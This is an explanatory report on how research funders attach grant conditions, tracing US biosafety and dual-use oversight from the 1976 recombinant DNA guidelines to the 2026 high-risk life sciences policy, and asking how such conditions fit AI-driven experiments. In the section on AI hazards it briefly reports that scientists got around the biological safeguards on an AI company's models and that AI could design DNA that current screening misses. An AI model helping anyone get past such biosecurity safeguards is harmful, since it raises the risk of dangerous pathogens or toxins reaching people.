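# Research funders and the safe use of AI in science: what grant conditions have achieved and what they could require

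## How a grant condition works

A grant condition is a requirement that a researcher or institution accepts in order to receive or keep research money. Public funders have long used such conditions to govern how scientists work as well as what they study. A university that takes the money may have to handle pathogens in a certain way, obtain consent from trial participants, publish its results or open its accounts to auditors. Because applying is voluntary, a funder can set terms without a new statute, within the bounds of national law. However, those terms do not bind a laboratory that runs on private money.

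Funders now have to decide whether to attach grant conditions to experiments that an AI system designs or runs. The record of older conditions is the best available guide to what that would achieve, and grant conditions work in much the same way from case to case.

### The documents that carry conditions

In the United States, each federal agency attaches terms to its awards. Most of those terms draw on the Uniform Guidance, a common rulebook that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) maintains. According to *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, a commentary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the text has counted as guidance because nobody had read OMB's statutory powers as letting it bind recipients directly. It binds them once the funding agency adopts it. Agencies then add their own terms. The National Institutes of Health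 (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, collects its terms in a Grants Policy Statement, and NIH (2026) confirmed in a March notice that the Statement supplies the standard terms for all its grants. NIH also changes its policies by publishing notices between editions of the Statement, so it can add a condition without issuing a new edition.

On 29 May 2026 OMB and 41 agencies proposed to replace the American rulebook with a regulation, according to *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. Under the draft, agencies could end discretionary grants "for convenience", meaning without any breach by the recipient. Congress has barred OMB from finishing the rewrite through 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Knott (2026), in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing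 Grant Rules*, reported that more than 100 organisations had complained that the National Science Foundation and the Education Department had proposed matching rules of their own without waiting for OMB.

Institutions that win funding from Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, sign a standard contract called the model grant agreement, which the European Commission (2026) last updated in June. Its Annex 5 contains special rules on matters such as ethics and security, and it prevails over the main text if the two conflict.

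China has separate rules for its two main channels of research funding. The National Natural Science Foundation funds basic research under the State Council's *国家自然科学基金条例* (2024), a regulation in force since 1 January 2025. *科技部 财政部关于印发《国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法》的通知* (2024), issued by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Finance, sets the management rules for the National Key R&D Program, which funds larger projects with set national goals. Under these rules, the institution that does the work signs a task agreement and receives the money in instalments as the work meets the agreement's terms.

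### From the call to the audit

In Horizon Europe, for example, the duty to do research ethically first appears in the call for proposals. Applicants then describe their project, and that description becomes an annex to the contract. Grant holders must comply with the call conditions when they carry out the work, so anything the Commission writes into a call still applies after the award.

The next step is the attestation, a signed statement by a researcher or institution that it has met a requirement or that the requirement does not apply. Horizon participants sign a declaration of honour, which covers grounds for exclusion from EU funding. Chinese funders require more signatures. Applicants to the Natural Science Foundation, their co-workers and their host institutions must all sign an integrity and ethics pledge, promising not to fabricate, plagiarize or do research that harms public health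 or national security. The Ministry of Science and Technology's call for international projects under the Key R&D Program, *科技部关于发布国家重点研发计划“政府间国际科技创新合作”等重点专项2024年度第二批项目申报指南的通知* (2024), required integrity pledges from the lead institution, the institutions in charge of sub-projects and the leaders of both. In the United States, a false attestation can also bring liability under the False Claims Act, a fraud statute.

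The duty becomes binding when the grant is awarded. The parties to a Horizon agreement are normally institutions, which the contract calls beneficiaries, and they answer to the funder for what their scientists do. (The Chinese regulation places duties on both the project leader and the host institution, and either can incur penalties.) Beneficiaries must also make sure that their obligations on ethics, security, conflicts of interest and record-keeping apply to subcontractors, and that EU auditors can inspect those subcontractors.

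An ordinary supplier holds no grant, so a funder can influence it only by telling grantees where to buy. The White House did this on 5 November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), everyone who receives federal life-science money must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. A supplier therefore has to earn certification or lose those customers.

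During the project, the beneficiaries report progress through an online portal, file a technical and financial report whenever a payment is due, and keep records that prove they did the work properly. They must immediately tell the funder about anything that affects their compliance. The Commission can send outside experts to review the project and visit the site, and it can start an audit after the project ends. The institution has 30 days to respond to a review or a draft audit report.

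The Chinese foundation gives more of the checking to the host institution. The host verifies that an application is truthful and complete, and inspects the original research records before forwarding each annual report and the final report to the foundation. The final report is due within 60 days of the project's end. The foundation relies mainly on spot checks and must publish the results.

### Sanctions

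Funders can respond to a breach with measures ranging from refusing an expense claim to imposing a ban. eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* reproduces the American list below from the Uniform Guidance.

| Sanction | United States | Horizon Europe | National Natural Science Foundation of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs disallowed | The agency refuses to pay for all or part of the activity in breach | The funder rejects ineligible costs and may cut the grant in proportion to the breach | The foundation cuts funding if a host institution misses the deadline to correct a breach |
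| Payment withheld | The agency holds payments until the recipient takes corrective action | The funder may suspend payments even on suspicion of a serious breach | The foundation pauses payments and sets a deadline for correction |
| Award suspended or terminated | The agency may do either, for the whole award or a part | The funder may do either, after 30 days for the institution to respond | The foundation revokes the award and recovers the money already paid |
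| Ineligibility for future funds | The agency withholds new awards or starts proceedings to debar the recipient | The EU may exclude the institution from its award procedures and fine it | The foundation bars project leaders for one to seven years, or for life in the gravest cases, and hosts for one to five |

Funders do not have to apply these measures in order. A US agency may first attach specific conditions to the award. If it determines that these cannot fix the problem, it may use any of the listed remedies, alone or in combination. If an institution repeatedly commits the same serious breach in one EU grant, the Commission may cut its other grants as well. For a large university, this is probably a more serious threat than losing a single project.

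China regularly imposes its heavier sanctions. *国家自然科学基金委有关科研失信案件通报* (2026), the National Natural Science Foundation of China's first batch of case notices for the year, describes a researcher at a Beijing university who paid a company to write a grant application in 2021. The foundation revoked the grant, recovered the money and barred the researcher from applying for five years. The ban began in May 2025, about four years after the application. Even a severe penalty can therefore come long after the misconduct, and it depends on someone finding out.

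### Risk assessment, oversight and disclosure

Most proposals for conditions on AI in research would require one of three things. The first is a risk assessment, in which the recipient works out what could go wrong and writes it down. Horizon beneficiaries already do a mild version of this when they enter "critical risks" in the reporting portal, though an entry may concern something as minor as a late equipment delivery.

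Oversight means that someone other than the researcher examines the work and has the power to change or stop it. For example, if the leader of a Chinese foundation project wants to make a major change to the research plan, the host institution must review the request and the foundation must approve it. For hazardous research or research on people, funders more often rely on an institutional review committee at the funded institution, which must examine certain research before or during the work.

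A disclosure requirement obliges the recipient to tell the funder or the public a particular fact. Under the Horizon agreement, an institution must notify the funder without delay of any conflict of interests, such as a family tie or a financial stake that could compromise its impartiality. Disclosure is the easiest of these requirements to write into a grant. Having to report may make people more careful, but disclosure achieves little else unless somebody reads the report and acts on it.

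### Compliance and effect

A recipient complies with a grant condition by doing what it requires, such as filing a plan or posting a result. The condition has an effect if it changes how people do research or reduces the harm that research causes. Funders can measure compliance from their own files, but effect is much harder to establish because they must compare what happened with what would have happened without the condition.

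Suppose a funder requires 200 laboratories to file a safety plan, and all 200 do. If those laboratories had ten accidents a year before the rule and still have ten a year afterwards, compliance is complete but there is no sign of an effect. The laboratories may have copied a template and ignored it. The careful ones may already have worked the way their plans describe, so that the rule only added paperwork, or the accidents may have come from a kind of work that the plans did not cover. An auditor who only checks whether each plan exists would notice none of this. A rule with poor compliance can also improve safety a good deal, if only half the laboratories file but those are the dangerous ones and they change their habits.

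The Chinese integrity pledge illustrates the difficulty. Everyone who applied to the foundation in 2025 had to promise not to plagiarise, so compliance with that requirement was presumably close to complete. Yet the foundation's notices list more than ten applications from that year containing material copied from other people's proposals. The pledge did not stop everyone, and the notices cannot show whether it stopped anyone, because people who decided against plagiarising would not appear in them.

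### AI-driven experiments and their hazards

AI-driven experimentation is research in which an AI system proposes, designs, runs or interprets experiments with some autonomy. Its fullest form is the self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. The Congressional Research Service says these laboratories can work "with minimal to no active human participation".

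In a hypothetical project, a team wants an enzyme that breaks down plastic at high temperature. The team starts with a biological design tool, an AI model that predicts or generates biological sequences or structures such as proteins or DNA. The model proposes 96 variants of a known enzyme, and a supplier makes the DNA for each. A robot inserts the DNA into bacteria, grows them, extracts the enzymes, heats each one with a piece of plastic and measures how much plastic dissolves. The 96 measurements go back to the model, which updates its estimate of which changes help and proposes 96 more variants. After ten rounds the laboratory has tested 960 enzymes, and the scientists may have looked closely at only the last few.

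This fits poorly with how grants work. Applicants describe a plan, reviewers approve it, and the recipient must ask before making a major change. The enzyme project's application could not have listed the seventh-round variants, because they depended on the results of the sixth round. No single round looks like a major change either, even if the tenth is very different from the first.

Governments worry most about dangerous biological or chemical products. A team could apply the same loop to a toxin and score each variant by its potency. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that AI could design hazardous DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss. It also notes that a design on a computer may not work until someone makes and tests it. That is less reassuring when a self-driving laboratory automates the making and testing. The risk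 can come from working scientists as well as from outsiders with bad intentions. According to the same briefing, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models, though it did not claim that they meant any harm. Research funders can influence scientists like these.

Accidents with unattended equipment are a more ordinary danger. A robot that runs overnight can overheat a reaction or spill a culture with nobody there to notice. Laboratories have long left machines running unattended, but a person used to choose what went into them. When software picks the reagents, no human may have considered whether they are safe together.

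The remaining hazard is false results in large numbers. If the sensor in the enzyme project reads too high at one corner of the plate, the model will treat the variants there as good and propose more like them, so a single fault will affect every later round. A human team can make the same mistake, but it works more slowly and has more chances to become suspicious. An auditor would need a log of what the software chose and on what data to trace such an error. The Horizon agreement requires beneficiaries to keep records that meet the accepted standards of their field, "if any", so how much a self-driving laboratory has to log depends on whether its field has settled on a standard.

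## US biosafety and dual-use rules, 1976 to 2024

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a fixed list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. For most other risky biology, the government has relied on conditions attached to research money, a practice it began within a few years of the first genetic engineering experiments.

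### Recombinant DNA and the biosafety committee

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few should wait.

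The meeting could not enforce its advice, but NIH funded much of the research. In June 1976 it issued guidelines on recombinant DNA and made them a condition of its grants. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice up to an isolated facility with airlocks and sealed cabinets. They also ranked host bacteria by how poorly they would survive outside the laboratory. An experiment's risk determined which containment level and host it needed. DNA from a harmless bacterium that already swapped genes with the host needed only the lowest level. Random fragments of primate DNA needed one of the two highest levels and a weakened host, because they might carry viruses able to infect people. NIH banned a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins.

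Each institution had to set up a committee to check that its scientists applied the right containment level. These became the institutional biosafety committees that any institution taking NIH money for recombinant DNA work must still have, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The researcher describes the planned experiment, and the committee checks the containment level, the facilities and the staff's training. For riskier work, it must approve the plan before the experiment starts. A few experiments, such as deliberately transferring drug resistance to bacteria, also need the NIH director's approval.

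The 1976 guidelines covered only projects that NIH funded, so a university could have run one experiment under the rules and a similar one, paid for by a foundation, without them. In 1978 NIH closed this gap by extending the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for it. A breach in a privately funded project could then cost the institution its NIH money for all recombinant DNA research. NIH sometimes punished individuals too. In 1981 it withdrew some grants from Martin Cline, a University of California physician who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval.

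The condition did not bind companies without NIH grants. In the late 1970s Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have bound them, but passed none. Many firms said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and in 1980 NIH added a voluntary procedure that let them submit projects for review without exposing trade secrets. Eli Lilly and Genentech, which were developing insulin made by bacteria, asked NIH for permission to grow batches above the guidelines' ten-litre limit, although no grant required it. They had reason to cooperate, since an accident would have brought lawsuits and probably a statute. Some cities imposed binding rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in 1977 required every laboratory in the city to follow the guidelines. However, NIH did not inspect the companies, so the evidence of their compliance comes mostly from firms that volunteered it.

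### Dual-use research

The guidelines dealt with accidents, but later experiments also raised fears of deliberate misuse. In 2012 two research teams reported that they had modified H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which biologists use as a stand-in for people. Critics feared that someone could use the results to make a weapon. Dual-use research is research done for good purposes whose results could also cause serious harm. US policy uses the term "dual use research of concern" for the most worrying part of it, work that somebody could directly misapply to threaten public health or national security.

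The government responded with two policies. In March 2012 it told funding agencies to review their portfolios for certain experiments on 15 listed agents and toxins. In September 2014 it gave duties to institutions as well. Researchers had to flag work that might qualify, a review committee at the institution had to assess it and draft a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency had to approve the plan. An institution could use its biosafety committee for this review. Following the pattern set in 1978, the 2014 policy covered work on the 15 agents at any institution with federal life-science funding, regardless of who paid for the particular project.

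A list of 15 agents is easy to apply, but it omits any agent that nobody has thought to add. The government was also worried about gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe a new or stronger trait. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for such work if it might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. NIH found 21 projects with affected experiments. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended a new review covering this research regardless of who funded it. But the review that ended the pause in December 2017 applied only to applicants for money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department.

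### The 2017 review

Under the 2017 framework, a funding agency had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen to a group of specialists at HHS. Such a pathogen was a microbe that scientists had made more contagious or more virulent and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The group weighed the risks and benefits, asked whether a safer method could answer the same question, and sent back a recommendation, which the agency could ignore. If the agency decided to fund the work, it wrote any extra precautions into the grant.

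By September 2022 the group had reviewed only three proposals, all on influenza, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Two were older projects subject to the 2014 pause, and HHS let them continue with added terms. The group found the third acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. By July 2025 the group had reviewed a fourth, which received no funding. GAO reported that NIH supports roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the dual-use list. Most of those would not have met the 2017 definition, so the comparison does not prove that NIH referred too few, but it does show how much depended on the decision to refer.

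GAO's main criticism in 2023 was that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated" for that decision. One expert told the auditors that some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as certain. NIH officials called the criteria clear, yet the NIH institute that funds most of this work, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), had told staff in its own guidance to err on the side of inclusion. GAO also criticised HHS for not publishing the reviewers' qualifications or explaining how they applied the criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed part in gain-of-function research.

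HHS knew almost nothing about privately funded research. White House officials could not tell GAO how much work on enhanced pathogens had private funding. Only the select agent programme applied to laboratories without federal funds, and only if they held a listed agent. HHS neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations to define the term and make the review more open, and by December 2025 it had not carried out either.

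### The 2024 policy and computer models

In May 2024 the White House science office merged the two dual-use policies and the 2017 review into one, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), effective from 6 May 2025. It divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, and its list of agents was much longer than the original 15. Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which still needed review above the level of the institution. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the policy a major step forward after more than two years of consultation.

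The policy also addressed in silico research, which is done only by computer. It encouraged institutions to oversee work that could produce computational models directly enabling someone to design a Category 2 pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. This included AI models and applied whoever funded the work. A laboratory would have needed approval to make such a pathogen physically, but oversight of the computer work was voluntary. The government set up no review for biological design tools, and a university that ignored the advice broke no grant condition.

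Nobody can say how well the 2024 policy would have worked, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, the president issued an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it. NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research that June, and a replacement policy followed in July 2026.

### EcoHealth Alliance

The government's best-documented attempt to enforce a condition on pathogen research involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how animal viruses reach people. NIAID awarded it a five-year grant on bat coronaviruses in May 2014, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The terms of a US grant extend to such partners, so EcoHealth was responsible for the Wuhan laboratory's work under the grant.

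In May 2016 NIAID staff read in a progress report that the project was building chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different coronaviruses, and asked whether the funding pause applied. EcoHealth replied that the viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous and offered to stop and report if any grew faster than benchmarks. NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply and turned the offer into a grant condition. If a chimera grew more than one log (ten times) better than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

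This condition was well designed in one respect. It set a number that the laboratory could check against its own results, whereas the words "reasonably anticipated" required a prediction of what an experiment would produce. Setting such a number would also suit AI-driven experiments, because nobody can describe their later rounds in the application.

NIAID administered the condition less well than it designed it. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the institute left it out of the 2017 award notice by mistake. NIAID restored the condition in June 2018 but dropped the explicit order to stop. Under the restored version, EcoHealth had to notify NIAID "immediately" of enhanced growth, and further research might require HHS review.

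EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due in September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021. NIH found that the report described an experiment that appeared to have crossed the one-log threshold, and EcoHealth had sent no separate notice. EcoHealth answered that it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report and that NIH's online system had locked it out. NIH's experts thought it more likely than not that the experiments were different, and HHS later cited computer logs to dispute the lockout claim. The original notebooks might have settled whether the experiments were the same, but they were in Wuhan. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and January 2022 and never received them.

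*The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found fault with both NIH and EcoHealth. The auditors reported that HHS rules required NIH to follow up on a late report within 30 days, and that NIH had waited almost two years. They agreed with NIH that a line in an annual report does not count as immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained what would. They also identified $89,171 in improper spending, out of roughly $8 million in the three awards they examined. The auditors did not judge the science. NIH told them that it did not believe either experiment had any connection with the virus that causes COVID-19.

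The sanctions came slowly. The dates below come from the audit, the 2025 memorandum and HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024), which suspended EcoHealth.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2020 | NIH terminates the coronavirus grant "for convenience" while it reviews allegations about the Wuhan laboratory |
| 8 July 2020 | NIH withdraws the termination, reinstates the grant and immediately suspends it |
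| 6 January 2022 | NIH adds special conditions to two newer EcoHealth grants |
| 19 August 2022 | NIH terminates the Wuhan institute's share of the grant |
| 19 September 2023 | HHS debars the Wuhan institute from federal funding |
| 15 May 2024 | HHS suspends EcoHealth from federal funding and proposes to debar it |
| 17 January 2025 | HHS debars EcoHealth until 14 May 2029 |

NIH had to reverse its first attempt to terminate an EcoHealth grant because the rules then did not allow an agency to end a grant for convenience, though OMB's 2026 draft regulation would. After that attempt, NIH awarded EcoHealth the two newer grants in June and September 2020. HHS eventually debarred EcoHealth, the heaviest sanction available, and on the same day debarred its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr.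 Peter Daszak* (2025). The debarments may make other grantees more careful with their paperwork.

The condition still failed to serve its main purpose, which was to let NIH step in while a worrying experiment was under way. NIH read the result more than two years after the reporting period ended. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists one of the audit's 15 recommendations as still open, which is that NIH define the process and timeline for "immediate" notification.

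### Whether the committees prevented harm

Biosafety committees have operated for about fifty years, and no epidemic is known to have come from recombinant DNA. For its 2026 report, GAO reviewed articles and official reports on gain-of-function research of concern, and none identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from it. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed knew of none. The eighth said that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and one of the seven considered both a laboratory accident and natural explanations possible.

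Even if the record is as clean as most of those experts think, it is only weak evidence that the committees work. Suppose that without them a serious escape would happen on average once in 50 years, and that they halve the rate. If escapes occur at random, the chance of no serious escape in 50 years is about 37 per cent without the committees and 61 per cent with them. There is also no good comparison group, because most universities that do this research take NIH money, and companies do different work. And the original danger was probably smaller than the scientists at Asilomar feared. NIH began relaxing its containment rules in 1978 as evidence accumulated that most recombinant organisms were harmless.

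Accidents happened in laboratories under much closer supervision. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent programme, sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory because they thought they had killed them. A month later government researchers found viable smallpox virus in a cold room. A committee that approves plans in advance is unlikely to catch either mistake. GAO found that NIH refers grantees to biosafety standards but does not monitor whether they follow them.

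There is better evidence that reviews changed research. One influenza team adopted safer methods, another project lost its chance of HHS funding, and the pause stopped experiments in several others. These changes count as effects as defined here, though nobody knows whether any of the abandoned experiments would have hurt someone. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings, so researchers could now gather more evidence by counting how often committees demand changes.

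### Scientists as their own judges

Supporters of self-governance argue that a committee of working biologists understands an experiment better than an outside inspector would, and that funders can amend grant rules faster than Congress can amend a law. The select agent programme supports the point about speed. The law lets CDC exempt laboratories from the programme's requirements for at most 60 days in a public health emergency, so CDC left the COVID-19 virus off the select agent list to avoid slowing testing and treatment research. NIH, in contrast, could loosen its guidelines whenever the evidence allowed. Cooperation also gives regulators information that inspectors might miss. In April 2021 an institution voluntarily told CDC that it planned to combine the COVID-19 virus with the original SARS virus, and CDC added such hybrids to the list that November.

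Critics answer that the people who judge a project often benefit from it. Committee members review their colleagues' projects, and their university keeps the grant. NIAID chose which of the proposals it wanted to fund to send to the HHS group, and every case the group had reviewed by September 2022 came from NIAID. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues more broadly that the government waits for something to go wrong, adopts the most readily available fix and leaves responsibility scattered across dozens of agencies. It recommends a dedicated federal body instead.

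GAO's 2023 audit only partly supports the critics. GAO faulted the unclear standard and the secrecy but reported no shortcoming in independence, since NIAID sent doubtful proposals to an internal committee rather than leaving them to a single programme officer. The conflict of interest is still most serious when a funder decides that a project needs no outside review, because such decisions usually go unexamined. NIH told GAO that EcoHealth's bat viruses fell outside the 2017 framework partly because nobody had shown that they infect humans. Yet studies from 2013 and 2015 had found that some related bat viruses could infect human cells. That is weaker evidence than a human infection, and NIH may have been right, but a more cautious reviewer could have referred the project. The inspector general did not examine the decision, saying it was a scientific question beyond the auditors' expertise.

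## The 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research

Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the office took more than fourteen months. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July.

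Earlier policies sent risky projects to a reviewer, who could let them proceed with precautions. The 2026 policy denies federal money to the most dangerous projects and sends doubtful cases to a single federal body. It also drops the lists of agents, so it can cover a project on any microbe or toxin.

### The seven outcomes

Under the policy, dangerous gain-of-function research is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

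1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or weakening a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resist treatments used in medicine or farming, or helping it evade detection
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues the agent infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
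7. creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The first outcome includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists think it is too early to ban work on them, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news article in *Science*.

As well as having an outcome on the list, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses after a crop disease spreads. This second test matters because biologists routinely produce some of the seven outcomes. A student who breeds antibiotic resistance into a harmless laboratory bacterium produces the third outcome, but nobody would expect the health system to suffer. For a pathogen, applying the test requires predicting the effects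 on society as well as the result of the experiment.

The policy sorts research into four groups:

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | None |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially" lead to a listed outcome and to serious harm | Possible after the federal review body has checked that the project does not belong in the banned group |
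| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or person of concern | None |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work |

The policy does not clearly separate the first two groups, although the difference decides whether a project can receive federal money at all. It defines "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood in the judgment of relevant experts, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that puts a project in the banned group. GAO had criticised HHS for a similar omission, leaving "reasonably anticipated" undefined in the 2017 framework. A footnote adds to the uncertainty with an instruction to weigh a project's possible contribution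 to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. Careful reviewers could therefore agree on the facts of an experiment but disagree about whether the government may fund it.

### Attestation and review

Before applying for federal life-science money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project falls into either gain-of-function group and attest to the decision in writing. Most researchers will presumably sign a negative attestation, stating that the project falls into neither. The institution must attest that the researcher's decision is correct, and an official it designates must certify that the application is accurate and truthful.

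If the project may qualify, the researcher has to work with a committee that the policy calls an institutional review entity. It needs at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge the research, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents, whereas an NIH biosafety committee must have two outside members. The researcher and the committee write a short risk-benefit analysis before the application goes in. If the agency is considering funding the project, they write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it cannot become dangerous gain-of-function research. Better containment is not enough, because the ban has no exception for secure laboratories.

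CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, points out that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need such a committee. One passage requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support research with gain-of-function potential, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding, which would include a small college with one grant on plant growth.

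The agency sends the assessment and the plan to the federal review body, officially called the independent third-party review body. Its members are to come from fields including microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, and their names will be public. The body should answer within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in expedited cases, and must report on its recommendations every year.

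Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer judge their own work. That is partly true. The old HHS group saw only the proposals that agencies chose to refer. The new body can also audit negative attestations and might find a project that the researcher and the agency both missed. However, the funding agencies set up the body, government officials may sit on it, and CITI Program reads the policy as leaving the final decision with the agency. Reason (2025) reported that biosafety advocates wanted public oversight outside the department that funds the research, which would have required Congress to act.

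The duties continue after the award. If a project that nobody referred develops gain-of-function potential, the researcher should halt it, analyse the risk with the committee and tell the agency. If the project may now fall into the banned group, the researcher must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline improves on EcoHealth's grant, under which NIH never explained what "immediately" meant. But that grant had a measurable trigger, tenfold growth, while the new policy leaves the researcher to judge when the 24 hours begin.

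Privately funded projects face weaker rules. An institution that takes federal life-science money must evaluate all its life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report any that falls in the two gain-of-function groups to its main federal funder once a year, but it does not have to stop that research. The policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent procedures, and states that not doing so may affect their future eligibility. The executive order had called for a strategy within 180 days on research without federal funding. The 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group and acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation.

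### Penalties and the False Claims Act

The policy gives agencies 180 days to put three terms into every life-science award, as far as existing law allows:

- The recipient confirms that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay.
- A breach by one recipient may count as a breach by that person's employer.
- A breach may lead to immediate loss of current funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science money.

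The term on payment is there because of the False Claims Act, which makes people liable if they knowingly obtain federal money through false statements. A university may be liable merely for claiming grant money while concealing a breach of a condition that mattered to the funder. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim. In a 2012 case about a training grant at Cornell, a federal appeals court counted the whole grant as the loss. On that basis, a university that drew $2 million through a false attestation could owe $6 million before penalties.

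The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually 15 to 30 per cent. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a suit over fabricated data in federal grants, and the former employee who brought it received $33.75 million. A technician who knows what happened in a laboratory may therefore be a bigger threat to a dishonest researcher than a federal auditor. Recoveries under the Act, which usually come mostly from health care, reached a record of nearly $7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *False Claims Act Year In Review* (2026).

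Whoever sues must prove that the false statement was material. The new term is meant to settle that in advance, but it may not. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not automatically make it material, and that courts should also consider whether the government keeps paying when it knows of a breach. If agencies ignore violations of the policy, they will weaken the False Claims Act cases they might later bring.

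Another obstacle is the Act's knowledge requirement, which covers deliberate lies and reckless disregard for the truth but not honest mistakes. A researcher who wrongly predicted that an experiment carried no substantial risk would be hard to sue. The grant sanctions are broader, because an institution or researcher can lose funding merely for failing to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function research that nobody anticipated.

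How much this deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught. The federal review body "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of negative attestations each year. A rough measure of deterrence is the expected penalty, which is the audit rate times the chance that an audit finds the problem times the size of the penalty. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a laboratory would lose $4 million in federal grants over five years of ineligibility, and a false attestation would save it $200,000 in delays and extra work.

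| Illustrative case | Audit rate | Chance that the audit finds a breach | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False attestation, audits at the maximum rate | 25% | 40% | $4 million | $400,000 |
| False attestation, few audits | 5% | 40% | $4 million | $80,000 |
| Honest attestation on a borderline project | 25% | 10% | $4 million | $100,000 |

Lying leaves a laboratory worse off on average at the maximum audit rate of 25 per cent, but better off at 5 per cent. The policy sets no minimum rate, and a high one would require many staff. If agencies received 10,000 negative attestations in a year, the body would have to conduct 2,500 audits to reach the maximum rate, whereas the old HHS group reviewed four proposals in about eight years. Deterrence depends just as much on the chance that an audit detects a lie, and an auditor who reads only the application will rarely discover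 that a laboratory planned something else.

In the last case, the researcher has told the truth as they see it, but there is a one-in-ten chance that an auditor would disagree. They therefore face an expected penalty of $100,000 and might reasonably choose a different project. Raising the penalty deters honest researchers as well as liars, while clearer definitions would mostly help the honest ones.

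### The AI clause

The policy covers AI in three sentences about in silico research. It applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came out of such research and would fall into either gain-of-function group. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if that research designs novel forms of biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy gives this group no power to review or stop a project, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described it as an oversight body.

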